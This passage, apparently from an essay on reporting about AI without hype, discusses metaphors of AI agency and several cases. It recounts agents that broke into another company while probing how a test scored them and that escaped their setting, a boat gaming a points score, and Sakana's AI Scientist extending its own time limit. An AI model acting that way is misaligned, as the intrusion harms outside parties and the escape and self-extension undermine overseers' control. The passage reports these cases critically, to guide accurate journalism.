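The rewritten item makes the boat seem more capable than the original did, which some critics of AI coverage would see as a risk. *Language of algorithms agency metaphors deliberations in AI* (2025) warns that careless terms and weak metaphors can spread into politics as myths about AI's unlimited potential, autonomy or unsubstantiated risks. AIhub's *Review of “Exploring metaphors of AI”* (2025) describes a project on how metaphors contribute to hype. Maas includes "trick" among his comparisons, for people who think AI's potential is exaggerated and hype distracts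 from social problems.

A company can also benefit from a story that makes its product seem alarmingly clever. Klonick made this complaint about OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion. A reporter who corrected the impression of incompetence by calling the agents brilliant would give the company free advertising.

Writers can limit exaggeration by saying exactly what a system was good at. The boat was good at collecting points in one lagoon, and its score is not evidence that it could plan, deceive or drive a real boat. When a claim about ability comes only from the company that sells the system, writers should say so.

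Naming the people who made the decisions helps readers see who was responsible. A fair one-sentence account of the Hugging Face case might be that OpenAI trained agents that broke into another company while trying to learn how a test would score them, after its staff had missed signs that agents were escaping. A longer account should add that most of the agents' attempts failed and that they had misunderstood the scorer. Those details make the agents look less like masterminds without making the attack seem harmless.

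Sometimes the evidence does not show that a system was capable. Models meant to detect pneumonia learned to recognize hospitals instead, and a story that called them cunning would be wrong. A reporter can accurately write that Sakana's AI Scientist tried to extend its own time limit after an experiment took too long, but calling this a "glitch" or saying that the system "outwitted its makers" would go beyond the evidence.
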